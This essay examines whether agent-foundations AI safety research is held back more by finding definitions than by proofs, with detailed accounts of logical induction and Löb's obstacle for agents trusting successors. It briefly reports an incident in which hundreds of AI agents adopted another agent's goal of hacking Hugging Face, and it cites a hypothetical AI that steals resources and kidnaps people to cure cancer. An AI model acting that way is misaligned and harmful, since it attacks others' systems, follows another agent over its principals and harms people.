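# Whether agent-foundations research is bottlenecked on definitions rather than proofs

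## What agent foundations is, and the claim that definitions are its hard step

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that seeks mathematical accounts of agency, goals, reasoning and corrigibility (the property of an AI that lets its operators correct it or shut it down). Much of the work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The purpose of the research is to give engineers accounts they could use to reason about how a very capable AI would behave before anyone switched it on.

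A typical question in the field is when a part of the world counts as pursuing a goal. A thermostat holds a room at a temperature, a chess program works towards checkmate, and a person saves for a house. Most people would say the person has a goal, hesitate over the thermostat, and have no rule for the cases in between. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to fellow mathematicians, uses a drone to show why a rule would be useful. The drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and even with a friendly goal it will leave the pizza in traffic if its map is wrong. Levine wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether a given AI system has them.

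A definition fixes what a word means, a theorem is a statement that follows from definitions and axioms, and a proof is the chain of steps by which it follows. For example, a whole number is even, by definition, if it is twice some whole number. That the sum of two even numbers is even is a theorem, and its proof is one line: 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A computer can check that proof, but it cannot check the definition in the same way, because a definition is neither true nor false. A definition is adequate if it picks out the concept people had in mind. Researchers can prove many correct theorems about a candidate definition (a precise statement proposed as the meaning of an informal concept) even if that definition is inadequate.

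In a small example from Levine, an AI tool for proving inequalities returns a correct, machine-checkable proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. He attributes this to a gap in the definition of what the tool should do, and no further checking of the proof would expose it. In safety work, a definition must also keep working when a capable system optimises hard against it. The researcher John Wentworth calls a definition that does this a "true name".

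### From MIRI's agenda to deconfusion

The field takes its name from a December 2014 research agenda. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) gives the agenda's original title as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI renamed it in 2016 to distinguish the programme from a second one on machine learning. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), as the agenda is now titled, sets three challenges: to create an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its makers give it, to specify beneficial goals formally, and to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably have made.

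Many of the technical problems in the agenda are requests for a definition. One begins "What, formally, is the induction problem", where induction means predicting what comes next from what came before. Ray Solomonoff had given a precise account in 1964, in which the hypotheses are computer programs, simpler programs get more weight, and a predictor scores well if it guesses the next observation. But his account puts the predictor outside the world it predicts, while a real machine is part of that world. A definition that covers the real machine would have to specify which possible worlds contain it, what makes one of those worlds simpler than another, and how to score the machine's performance. Soares and Fallenstein had no conjecture to prove here because they lacked the terms to state one.

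Agent-foundations researchers took computer chess as their model of success. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. Nobody can build the whole tree, but the description defines what a practical program approximates. The paper that uses this example also argues that one could perhaps ask a powerful machine for better approximations to ideal probabilistic reasoning, but that before anyone had probability theory, it would have been far harder to delegate the task of "finding good ways to revise how confident you are about claims".

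The agenda's passage on logical priors fits this picture less well. Logical priors are the probabilities that a reasoner gives to mathematical statements before it has proved or refuted them. Soares and Fallenstein attribute part of the difficulty to uncertainty about which properties a good prior should have and which it could have. Proofs can settle which properties are possible. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined a desirable prior, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no computation can even approximate it. Their proof ruled out a candidate definition, so proofs played some part in the search for definitions from the start.

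In November 2018 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called the aim of this work "deconfusion" in a research update that several colleagues helped to write. Deconfusing a topic means becoming able to think about it "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gives the example of infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. At twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts developed by Georg Cantor and others. The best mathematicians of 1700 lived before those concepts and had been just as confused as he was at ten, though he was no better a mathematician than they were.

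Cantor counted two collections as equal in size if one can pair off their members with none left over. If we add eight new objects to the counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on), we can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, and each old number n with n + 8. Everything has a partner, so infinity plus eight is the same infinity. But "infinity minus infinity" has no single value, which resolves the ten-year-old's second question. Removing the even numbers from the counting numbers leaves infinitely many, while removing every number above 8 leaves eight.

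Nearly all the difficulty in this example was in finding the definition, and the proof was trivial. Soares does not mention that the same definition of size also led to a problem that took 85 years to resolve. In 1878 Cantor used it to ask whether any collection is larger than the counting numbers and smaller than the set of points on a line. The question was precise, but it took logicians until 1963 to show that the standard axioms do not settle it.

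Soares thought that AI alignment was still at a muddled stage. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at chess and Go, seem harmless partly because they reason about a board and not about the real world. But Soares admitted that he could not explain what reasoning about the real world is without talking nonsense. It cannot require a correct model of physics, since ancient hunters did it with no notion of physical law. He wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that nobody could yet name this one. He also expected the naming to be serial work, in which some confusions cannot be resolved until others have been. If so, a thousand provers working in parallel would help less than you would expect from their number. In the same update, though, he announced a new line of research that would use software experiments to work on the confusions, and there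 progress did increase with the hours that engineers put in.

Deconfusion is a looser aim than finding definitions, and Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, separate several arguments that its defenders tend to merge. In the plain deconfusion argument, researchers need to become much less confused, but they don't need an exact theory. A stronger argument requires a theory that lets people build at least one advanced AI whose behaviour they can understand and predict. The most demanding version requires a theory that covers any AI that anyone happens to build. The difference affects how hard the definitions are to find, because a builder can design a system to fit a definition of "goal", while someone predicting an arbitrary neural network must apply the definition to a system that wasn't designed to fit it.

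### Between mathematics and science

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, tries to explain why outsiders find the field hard to classify. Scientists look for theories that fit observations, while mathematicians derive theorems that are valid given their axioms, whether or not they describe anything in the world. Altair wants to understand a real phenomenon, agents, by almost purely mathematical means, but is not yet sure "what mathematical objects are the right ones". *Deconfusion*, a page on the wiki of Altair's research group, Dovetail, describes the same problem among researchers who have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have provable properties, but who are still too confused to define them. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* adds that the field has no agreed concepts or methods, which is why the group states many of its problems as searches for definitions.

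Altair runs no experiments and sees no use for them, because the powerful agents in question do not exist and would be too dangerous to make, and the AI models of 2025 did not show the phenomenon. In Altair's view, the field lacks understanding of facts it already has. The precedent is computability. Alan Turing's 1936 paper defined computation in a way that captured what engineers wanted to build, and after that people could answer important questions about computers without further empirical checks.

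A long comment under the essay, by a reader from outside AI safety, disputes the precedent of computation. The critic argues that computation may be a one-off, an intuitive idea that happened to have a clean formal core, and that people forget the many ideas that didn't. The critic adds that we learn through experiments whether a formal framework corresponds to anything, and that a theory of agency deserves little trust if it explains nothing about humans, who are agents of a sort, or current models, which are partly agents. Another commenter responded with Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines, which all began as pure thought. The critic replied that such theories proved their worth only after experiments had tested and corrected them.

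Neither side disputes that finding the right concept is the hard part. They disagree about how to tell when it has been found, and about whether a tidy definition of agency exists. The critic's point about current models is also stronger now. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took on the goal, supplied by another AI agent, of hacking the site Hugging Face. Altair could still say that these are not the powerful optimisers the theory is for, but the claim that there is "no data" has become harder to defend.

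### The view from 2026

Mathematicians in general have long said something similar. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, complained that the popular picture of the subject, in which people state definitions and then prove theorems, leaves out where the questions come from. The complaint has become urgent because AI systems now prove so much. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, describes the cost of a correct proof as "falling toward zero", after AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. In his view, the scarce resource becomes agreement among researchers about why a result matters and how they could take it further. He adds that people still have to choose which problems are worth formulating.

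In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems in May. Expert referees accepted at least one solution for seven of the problems. Abouzaid and colleagues hold that finding the right definitions and frameworks matters at least as much as proving, but concede that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it. This kind of benchmark therefore tests proving, which agent-foundations researchers call the easy step.

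*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, one of that year's Fields medallists, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would produce insightful definitions as well as proofs. The essay rejects this prediction, arguing that proving theorems is not the main purpose of mathematics. This is a weak answer because Tsimerman's prediction included definitions. If he is right, finding definitions could be the hardest step for people and still not delay the field for long.

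The largest effort to automate alignment theory comes from people who share the field's view of definitions. In June 2026, staff of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and of Timaeus, a group that applies learning theory to alignment, founded a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). Irving, its chief founder, renamed it Resolution two weeks later. Coefficient Giving granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

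In its launch post, Resolution cites AI's recent progress in mathematics as a reason to think automated alignment research may now be possible. But it adds that research also takes judgment about which theorems to prove, and that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions". People acquire that judgment through long experience and close mentoring, and the founders write that current models certainly have less of it than the best researchers. They plan to gather people with good judgment, have models do mathematics and run experiments under their supervision, and use theory and experiment as two separate filters against false progress.

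Resolution has since added an agent-foundations team. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni as members, and promises research in the spirit of the old MIRI group. The team is working on what concepts are, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory. Each project starts from a notion that still lacks a formal statement. The team joined partly to try using AI to speed up its research, though Gillen writes that he is unsure how much this will help.

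### A form in which the claim could fail

The claim that definitions are the bottleneck is hard to refute unless it is made more precise. In 2015 MIRI described choosing its problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for instance with plenty of computing power and very simple goals. We can similarly ask how much faster agent foundations would move if anyone could submit a precisely stated claim and receive a proof or disproof, wherever one exists, without effort.

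Let p be the share of the field's working time spent proving things already stated precisely. If proofs became instant and nothing else changed, the field would move 1/(1 − p) times as fast, which is 1.25 times as fast if p is 0.2 and 10 times as fast if p is 0.9. Instant proofs would also speed up the rest of the work by some factor s, because researchers often find out that a definition is bad by trying to prove something from it, and they could try many candidates in a week. The total speedup is then s/(1 − p), and the bottleneck claim is that p is small and s is close to 1.

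The factor s could even fall below 1. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, expects "proof indigestion", in which correct proofs pile up faster than people can read them and work them into a theory. A small field might then spend its attention on theorems it did not need.

Nobody has records of researchers' time from which to calculate p, so the evidence has to come from the history of particular results. That history favours the claim if researchers took years to find the right statement and then proved it quickly. It counts against the claim if problems with agreed, precise statements stayed open because nobody could find a proof, or if researchers learned the right definition from a proof.

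In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a forum thread from March 2026, a researcher who works with David Lorell reports that the two tried to hand some of their work to a language model about once a day. The models were most useful as a search engine for known facts. They occasionally finished a proof that was conceptually simple but technically dense, and they were almost always useless for anything novel. This is consistent with a low p and an s near 1, but it is only one pair's experience. When someone later asked about the stronger Claude Fable and Sol models, the answer was that testing was still under way.

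People who claim that definitions are the hard step often also claim that finding them requires knowing what people mean and care about. Some problems in the 2014 agenda require this knowledge and others don't. The question of which probabilities a reasoner should give to unproved arithmetic statements doesn't involve people, but the question of what an operator intends does. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a machine that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects, when the intended goal was to cure cancer without doing anything bad. They conclude that the machine must model its operators, because what counts as "anything bad" depends on culture and shared human knowledge. "Agent", "goal" and "corrigible" lie somewhere between these two cases. They may be natural abstractions, concepts that many different minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured. If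 so, defining them could still be the hard step even though it wouldn't require knowledge of people.

A prover without human models would be an AI that finds proofs or disproofs of precisely stated claims, and whose developers train and use it so that it learns as little as possible about people. Some researchers think this would make it safer. Today's leading provers are not of this kind. If writing definitions requires knowledge of people, such an AI could do only the proving, and its value to agent foundations would depend on how much the field gains from getting proofs without human effort.

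## Logical induction: a result that waited for its definition

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published it in September 2016, and Garrabrant later wrote an account, with dates, of how they found it, so we can roughly compare the time they spent looking for a definition with the time they spent proving things about it.

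### Uncertainty about mathematics

Finding out how a coin landed takes an observation, but someone who does not know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even could find out by calculation alone. Researchers call the second kind of ignorance logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory cannot represent it. One of the theory's rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone who obeys the rule must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In effect, the theory describes reasoners who already know every consequence of what they know. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

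Real reasoners don't have that knowledge and often lack the time or computing power to get it. A program choosing between two sorting methods could run both on its data to see which is faster, but by then the data would already be sorted. MIRI's *New report* (January 2015) stated that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under these limits existed.

It was also unclear what a satisfactory theory would look like. Researchers used intuition to list properties a good reasoner should have, then investigated which were possible. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) lists seventeen of these properties, collected from several decades of literature.

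| Requirement | In plain words | Does logical induction meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computable | An algorithm can produce the probabilities | Yes, by design |
| 2. Coherent in the limit | After endless thought, the probabilities are logically consistent | Yes |
| 3. Approximately coherent | Claims known to exclude each other get at most 100% in total, even before any proof | Yes |
| 4. Statistical patterns | About 10% for "this distant digit of π is a 7" | Yes |
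| 5. Calibrated | Of the claims given 80%, about 80% are true | Yes |
| 6. Non-dogmatic | No certainty without proof | Yes |
| 7. Uniformly non-dogmatic | Some probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Yes |
| 8. Universally inductive | In the end, predicts at least about as well as Solomonoff's ideal predictor | Yes |
| 9. Approximately Bayesian | Sensible conditional probabilities | Yes |
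| 10. Introspective | Knows what it believes | Yes |
| 11. Self-trusting | Expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Yes |
| 12. Approximately inexploitable | Nobody can in practice win unlimited money by betting against it | Yes, by design |
| 13. Gaifman inductive | Becomes certain of "for every x" once it has seen every case | No; impossible together with 1 and 2 |
| 14. Efficient | Runs fast enough to use | No |
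| 15. Decision-rational | Spends its effort on the claims that matter for a decision | No |
| 16. Counterpossibles | Sensible answers about what would follow from a falsehood | Unclear |
| 17. Old evidence | A new theory gets credit for explaining known facts | Unclear |

Sawin and Demski's proof against Hutter's prior also implies that no computable method can meet requirement 13 together with non-dogmatism and even a weak form of coherence, so anyone looking for a definition had to give up one of these.

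The final definition rests on requirement 12, which also had a long history. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for whoever accepts it, whatever happens. In the 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea to justify the laws of probability, arguing that a rational person's odds should never allow a Dutch book. Their version is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that you don't can take your money. Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Ellery Eells, in 1990, both asked for a weaker version, but nobody found one that worked. The table makes the solution look more inevitable than it was, because the researchers drew up the list when they already had the answer.

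### Candidates that met some of the requirements

In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined a coherent assignment of probabilities to logical sentences as one in which every theorem gets probability 1 and, if two sentences exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. This describes a reasoner who has already deduced every theorem, and no algorithm can compute it. In 2012 Abram Demski proposed an algorithm whose probabilities change over time and settle on a coherent assignment in the limit.

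Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) explained in *Inductive Coherence* why coherence in the limit is too weak. An algorithm can satisfy it and still give a statement any probability at all until it finds a proof. It might give 100% to both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" until it has run the program, when the probabilities are no longer useful. Their replacement, inductive coherence, constrains the probabilities before that point. Suppose a fast program lists triples of sentences, and in each triple exactly one sentence is provably true. The sum of the three probabilities must then approach 1 as the list goes on, even if the proofs grow too long for the algorithm to keep up with the list. Benya Fallenstein showed that a modified form of Demski's algorithm meets this condition.

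Inductive coherence covers logical relations between sentences but not frequencies, such as the 10% for a distant digit of π. Garrabrant had devised a test for frequencies, which he named the Benford test after the law that about 30% of the numbers in many collections begin with a 1. An algorithm passes if it learns to assign the right frequency to statements that look random to any fast program, such as statements about the first digits of numbers too large to compute. He found an algorithm that passed, but its probability for a single sentence did not obviously converge. When the papers on the two properties came out in spring 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that each problem now had a solution and that the two solutions looked hard to reconcile.

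In a 2015 forum discussion, *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*, one participant described the requirements as a "litmus test" for new ideas. The participant expected the ideal probabilities and the algorithm approximating them to be worked out together.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

The definition that does both jobs treats probabilities as prices. On each day n = 1, 2, 3, …, an algorithm called the market gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%.

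A deductive process is a computable list of proved theorems that grows from day to day, and Dₙ is the list on day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a rule that gives an order for each day, such as "buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ". The order may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but it must vary continuously with them. A program must also be able to write out the strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵.

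To define exploitation, we need a value for the trader's holdings while most sentences are still undecided. A world is any assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if everything in Dₙ is true in it. The trader's cash and shares together have a definite value in each plausible world. If Tᵢ is the trade on day i, then W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is the value in world W of everything traded through day n. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day n and every world plausible on that day, are bounded below but not above, which means its possible winnings are unlimited even though its possible losses are limited.

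A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, derives the other properties from this single criterion.

Suppose a sentence's price alternates forever between 0.3 and 0.7. A trader buys one share at 0.3, sells it at 0.7, and repeats, never holding more than one share. After the first purchase, it is down 0.3 in the worlds where the sentence is false. After the first sale, it has 0.4 in cash in every world, which is enough to cover the next purchase. Each cycle adds another 0.4, so after k cycles the trader has 0.4k, and it never risks a total loss of more than 0.3. The trader therefore exploits the market, whether or not the sentence is true and whether or not anyone ever proves it. The same strategy works against any price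 that keeps moving back and forth across a gap, so in a logical inductor the price of every sentence must converge.

The limit of one share is necessary. Suppose the price stays at 0.3 for ten days, rises to 0.7, then returns to 0.3 for a hundred days, and so on. A trader that bought a share on every low-priced day would stake $3, then $30, then $300. It would profit in every round, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market. The rule must also be continuous, so the trader gradually reduces its purchases to zero as the price rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and its sales to zero as the price falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Its trades at 0.3 and 0.7 stay the same.

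Two features of the definition are easy to get wrong. The first is that shares are valued by plausible worlds. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that under the simpler rule of paying out only when someone proves the sentence, prices would only predict which sentences are provable. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5, and once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If shares paid out only on proof, this trader would never get anything, and nothing would push the two prices up to a total of at least $1.

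The second is continuity, which lets the market set a stable price even for a sentence χ that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy χ whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would be stable. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, so the market can settle there.

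### How the algorithm works

The definition would be useless if no market satisfied it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some computable market satisfies it, and their construction is short enough to sketch.

With a single trader, the market must set prices on day n given how the trader's order depends on them. We can adjust any list of prices by adding to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and cutting off the results at 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. If the trader buys φ at those prices, the price of φ must already be 1, since otherwise the adjustment would have raised it. If the trader sells φ, the price must likewise be 0. The trader can't profit in either case, because it is paying $1 for a share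 worth at most $1 or giving a share away for nothing. A computer can search for fractions close enough to the fixed point that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world, which adds up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar over all days.

To deal with every trader at once, the algorithm combines them into one. It lists all polynomial-time traders, and for the k-th trader and each whole number b, it makes a copy that cuts down its orders so that it never loses more than b dollars. Each copy gets the weight 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾, and their weighted sum is a single large trader. Only the first n traders take part on day n, which keeps the calculation finite. If any trader on the list exploited the market, one of its copies would too, and the large trader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited winnings. The other copies together could lose at most $2 (the sum of b × 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾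 over all k and b), so the large trader would also exploit the market. But the market sets its prices so that the large trader can never be more than $1 ahead, so no trader on the list can exploit it.

### What follows from the criterion

The algorithm was built to meet only requirements 1 and 12, and requirements 2 to 11 follow. Each proof describes a trader that would profit if the market lacked the required property, so a market without that property cannot be a logical inductor.

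If the price of a proved theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 10 cents each time without risk, so the price must approach $1. A similar trader forces prices up even before theorems are proved. Suppose a fast program lists theorems whose proofs get longer and longer. If the n-th theorem's price on day n were well below $1 for infinitely many n, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1, and buy another. The market must therefore learn to price the n-th theorem near $1 by day n, perhaps long before it is proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

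Proving non-dogmatism requires a slightly more sophisticated trader. If the price of a sentence that nobody can refute sank to 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It would never spend more than a total of $1, but its holdings would grow without limit, and on every day there would be a plausible world in which each share was worth $1.

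Calibration works in a similar way. Suppose only 60% of the sentences priced near 80 cents are true. A trader who sold them would gain about 20 cents a share on average. So if the frequency of truth among those sentences settles anywhere, it settles near 80%. But it may never settle. Imagine groups of one, ten, a hundred and a thousand sentences, and so on, where the sentences in each group are all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit of π. The right probability for each sentence is 50%, but the running frequency of truth swings back and forth forever. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the frequency keeps returning close to the stated probability.

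### How much of the work was definition

Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* begins in June 2013, when he was thinking about how to combine different probabilities for the same event. He developed a proposal, conjectured that it converged, and tried with Demski to prove it. They gave up in 2014 because some observations could drastically lower probabilities, which convinced them the proposal was bad. A prover could have settled their conjecture quickly, but the result would have been a theorem about the wrong definition.

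In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant noticed that the Benford test and coherence in the limit were both special cases of one property. A market has this property if no gambler who sees its prices each day and starts with finite wealth can win without limit. Jessica Taylor pointed out that continuity would make such a market possible, as it had in earlier MIRI work, and they proved the same day that one exists. The team spent another six months tidying the theory, but hardly needed to improve the algorithm. By this account, it took 32 months to find the criterion and a day to prove the central theorem. When Nate Soares explained deconfusion in 2018, he quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, as saying that logical induction had "only a moderate amount of math".

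The contrast is real, but the 32 months weren't all spent on definitions. Garrabrant proposed the Benford test in August 2014, and it took until March 2015 to find an algorithm that passed it, one he calls "really hacky and ugly". He defined inductive coherence in July 2015 without knowing whether any algorithm had the property, and Fallenstein found one a couple of months later. From about May 2015 his goal was a single algorithm that would both pass the Benford test and converge to a coherent limit, which took nine more months. Once someone has written the conditions down exactly, each of these is a question of whether an algorithm with certain properties exists, and a prover can work on that. (MIRI's remark that the two solutions looked hard to reconcile is weak evidence about the last step. By Garrabrant's dates the team had reconciled them two months earlier and was still deciding whether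 to publish.)

It is hard to say what a prover would have produced in May 2015. Garrabrant writes that the first algorithm to meet both conditions had basically all the properties in the final paper, so the prover's answer might have given the team most of logical induction. But it might also have been a patchwork that was correct, as ugly as the first Benford algorithm, and no help in suggesting the betting criterion. Garrabrant hoped that having to meet both conditions at once would lead to something cleaner, and it did, though this wasn't guaranteed.

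I therefore take this case as good evidence that little of the time went into proving the final theorem, but much weaker evidence that faster proofs would not have helped. In the terms used earlier, p looks small, though the many pages of proofs in the paper's appendix also took work. The factor s could have been well above 1, because the team found the criterion by comparing two problems it had already solved.

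### What the definition leaves out

The criterion concerns only long-run behavior. A market that charged one cent for "1 + 1 = 2" on each of its first million days, and then behaved perfectly, would still be a logical inductor, because a trader's winnings from finitely many days are limited. The definition therefore gives an engineer no assurance about a logical inductor's beliefs on any particular day.

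There is also no general way to calculate how long a theorem's price takes to settle near $1. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every theorem, a day after which its price stays within any chosen distance of $1. We could then test whether an arbitrary sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence were provable, the search would eventually find a proof. If it were not, non-dogmatism implies that its price would not converge to $1, so we would eventually see the price farther from $1 than the formula allows for a theorem. This would be a general method for deciding provability, and logicians have shown that none exists.

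Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm is not meant for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which nobody can run but which resembles many practical methods. They suggested testing a cut-down version with simple traders and approximate prices, but left the experiment to others. They restrict traders to polynomial time partly for convenience. Limiting traders to less computation would make the market faster to run, but its prices would reflect fewer patterns.

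Other gaps matter more to a theory of agents. The logical induction algorithm has no way to direct its computation toward a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It also offers no guarantee about what would follow if a false statement were true. A deterministic agent that compares three actions has to evaluate what would happen if its own program gave an output that it will not give. The probability that the inductor assigns to that output goes to 0, and the logical induction criterion does not constrain probabilities conditional on it.

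MIRI's own scores show progress slowing after the paper. On a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* rated the area containing logical uncertainty at 5 for both 2015 and 2016, and at 2 for 2017. Its examples of newer work include a Bayesian version of logical uncertainty and "An Untrollable Mathematician". By 2024 the framework had become a standard reference point. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. Soares was more modest in 2018, when he thought logical inductors gave a clue about why people say "probably" in mathematics, but not a full answer to how such reasoning works.

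## Problems that were stated precisely and then needed proofs

Unlike logical induction, some problems in agent foundations were stated precisely almost from the start. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI asked when an agent that acts only on proofs would approve of building another agent that reasons the same way. A theorem proved by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 seemed to rule out such approval. Researchers knew what they wanted to prove, but it was hard to find formal systems that got around the theorem.

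### Trusting a successor by proof

An AI that can rewrite its own code, or build a better AI, might remove its own safeguards in the process. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a set of properties as one that "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. The properties then repeat over time, as a tile pattern repeats across a floor.

In the 2013 version, the agent reasons in a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic with some added axioms about the world. It takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. Suppose it considers building a successor that is better at finding proofs but uses the same theory and the same rule. The agent can't work out in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, it would have little need for a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle therefore requires an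 account of trust to work even if the first agent knows only general facts about how the second one reasons.

1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent has to prove step 2 in T. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and let φ be "b is safe". Step 2 is then □φ → φ. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The agent doesn't know which action its successor will choose, so it has to prove step 2 for every available action. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that all of these actions are safe, including the disastrous ones. A theory that proves only truths can't do this, so the agent never approves the successor.

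The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that means "if T proves this sentence, then φ", so ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Assume that T proves □φ → φ, and reason inside T. Suppose □ψ. Then T proves □ψ → φ, because that is what ψ means. T also proves □ψ, because it can check its own proofs. So T proves φ, and φ is true by the assumption. This derives φ from □ψ, and the implication □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ. T therefore proves ψ, so it also proves □ψ, and from □ψ and □ψ → φ it proves φ.

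The simplest workaround gives the successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T plus axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can carry out step 2 for a successor that uses T. But each successor must use a weaker theory than its predecessor, so an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ has at most a hundred generations of successors before one of them can't approve anything.

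A technique called parametric polymorphism replaces the fixed hundred steps with a variable, k. The agent looks for a proof that a plan is safe for k more steps, whatever k is. Its successor has to be safe for only k − 1 steps, and can use the same rule because k − 1 is just as unspecified as k. According to a comment under *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the drawback is that designers must split the safety condition into conditions on single time steps. Fallenstein found a stronger version that uses infinite ordinals and allows goals such as "do X eventually, but choose the deadline later", though some goals remain hard to express.

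Another construction, the consistency waterfall, uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is a weaker property than truth, but it is enough for prohibitions such as "no bad state ever occurs". If that claim were false, a finite calculation would find the bad state, so a theory that proved the claim would be inconsistent. The argument doesn't work for a goal such as "press the button some day". Such goals also lead to the procrastination paradox, in which each agent trusts its successor to press the button, so none of them ever does. A formal system for self-modifying agents must therefore let an agent trust a successor enough to build it, but not so much that the agents put off the task forever.

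All of this was proof work on a precise question, and a fast prover would have helped. Critics, including some in the field, objected that it was the wrong question, because nobody needs an agent to prove strictly that its successor is safe. People trust each other, and engineers trust bridges, on weaker grounds. Defenders of the strict version replied that an agent might modify itself a billion times, that a one-in-a-million chance of error in each change would then lead to about a thousand errors, and that formal proof is the only known way to be much surer than that. This is a fair argument for high confidence in each change, but a weaker one for the rule that the agent must never act without a proof, which is what made Löb's theorem an obstacle.

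Stuart Armstrong pointed out, also in 2013, that the obstacle disappears for agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues proved this in 2025 for updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. They describe an agent by its policy, a rule that gives an action for each possible observation. A self-modifying action fixes what the policy will do at some later observation. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. Their proof, which takes a few lines, shows that for every self-modifying policy there is another that behaves the same way without modifying itself and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

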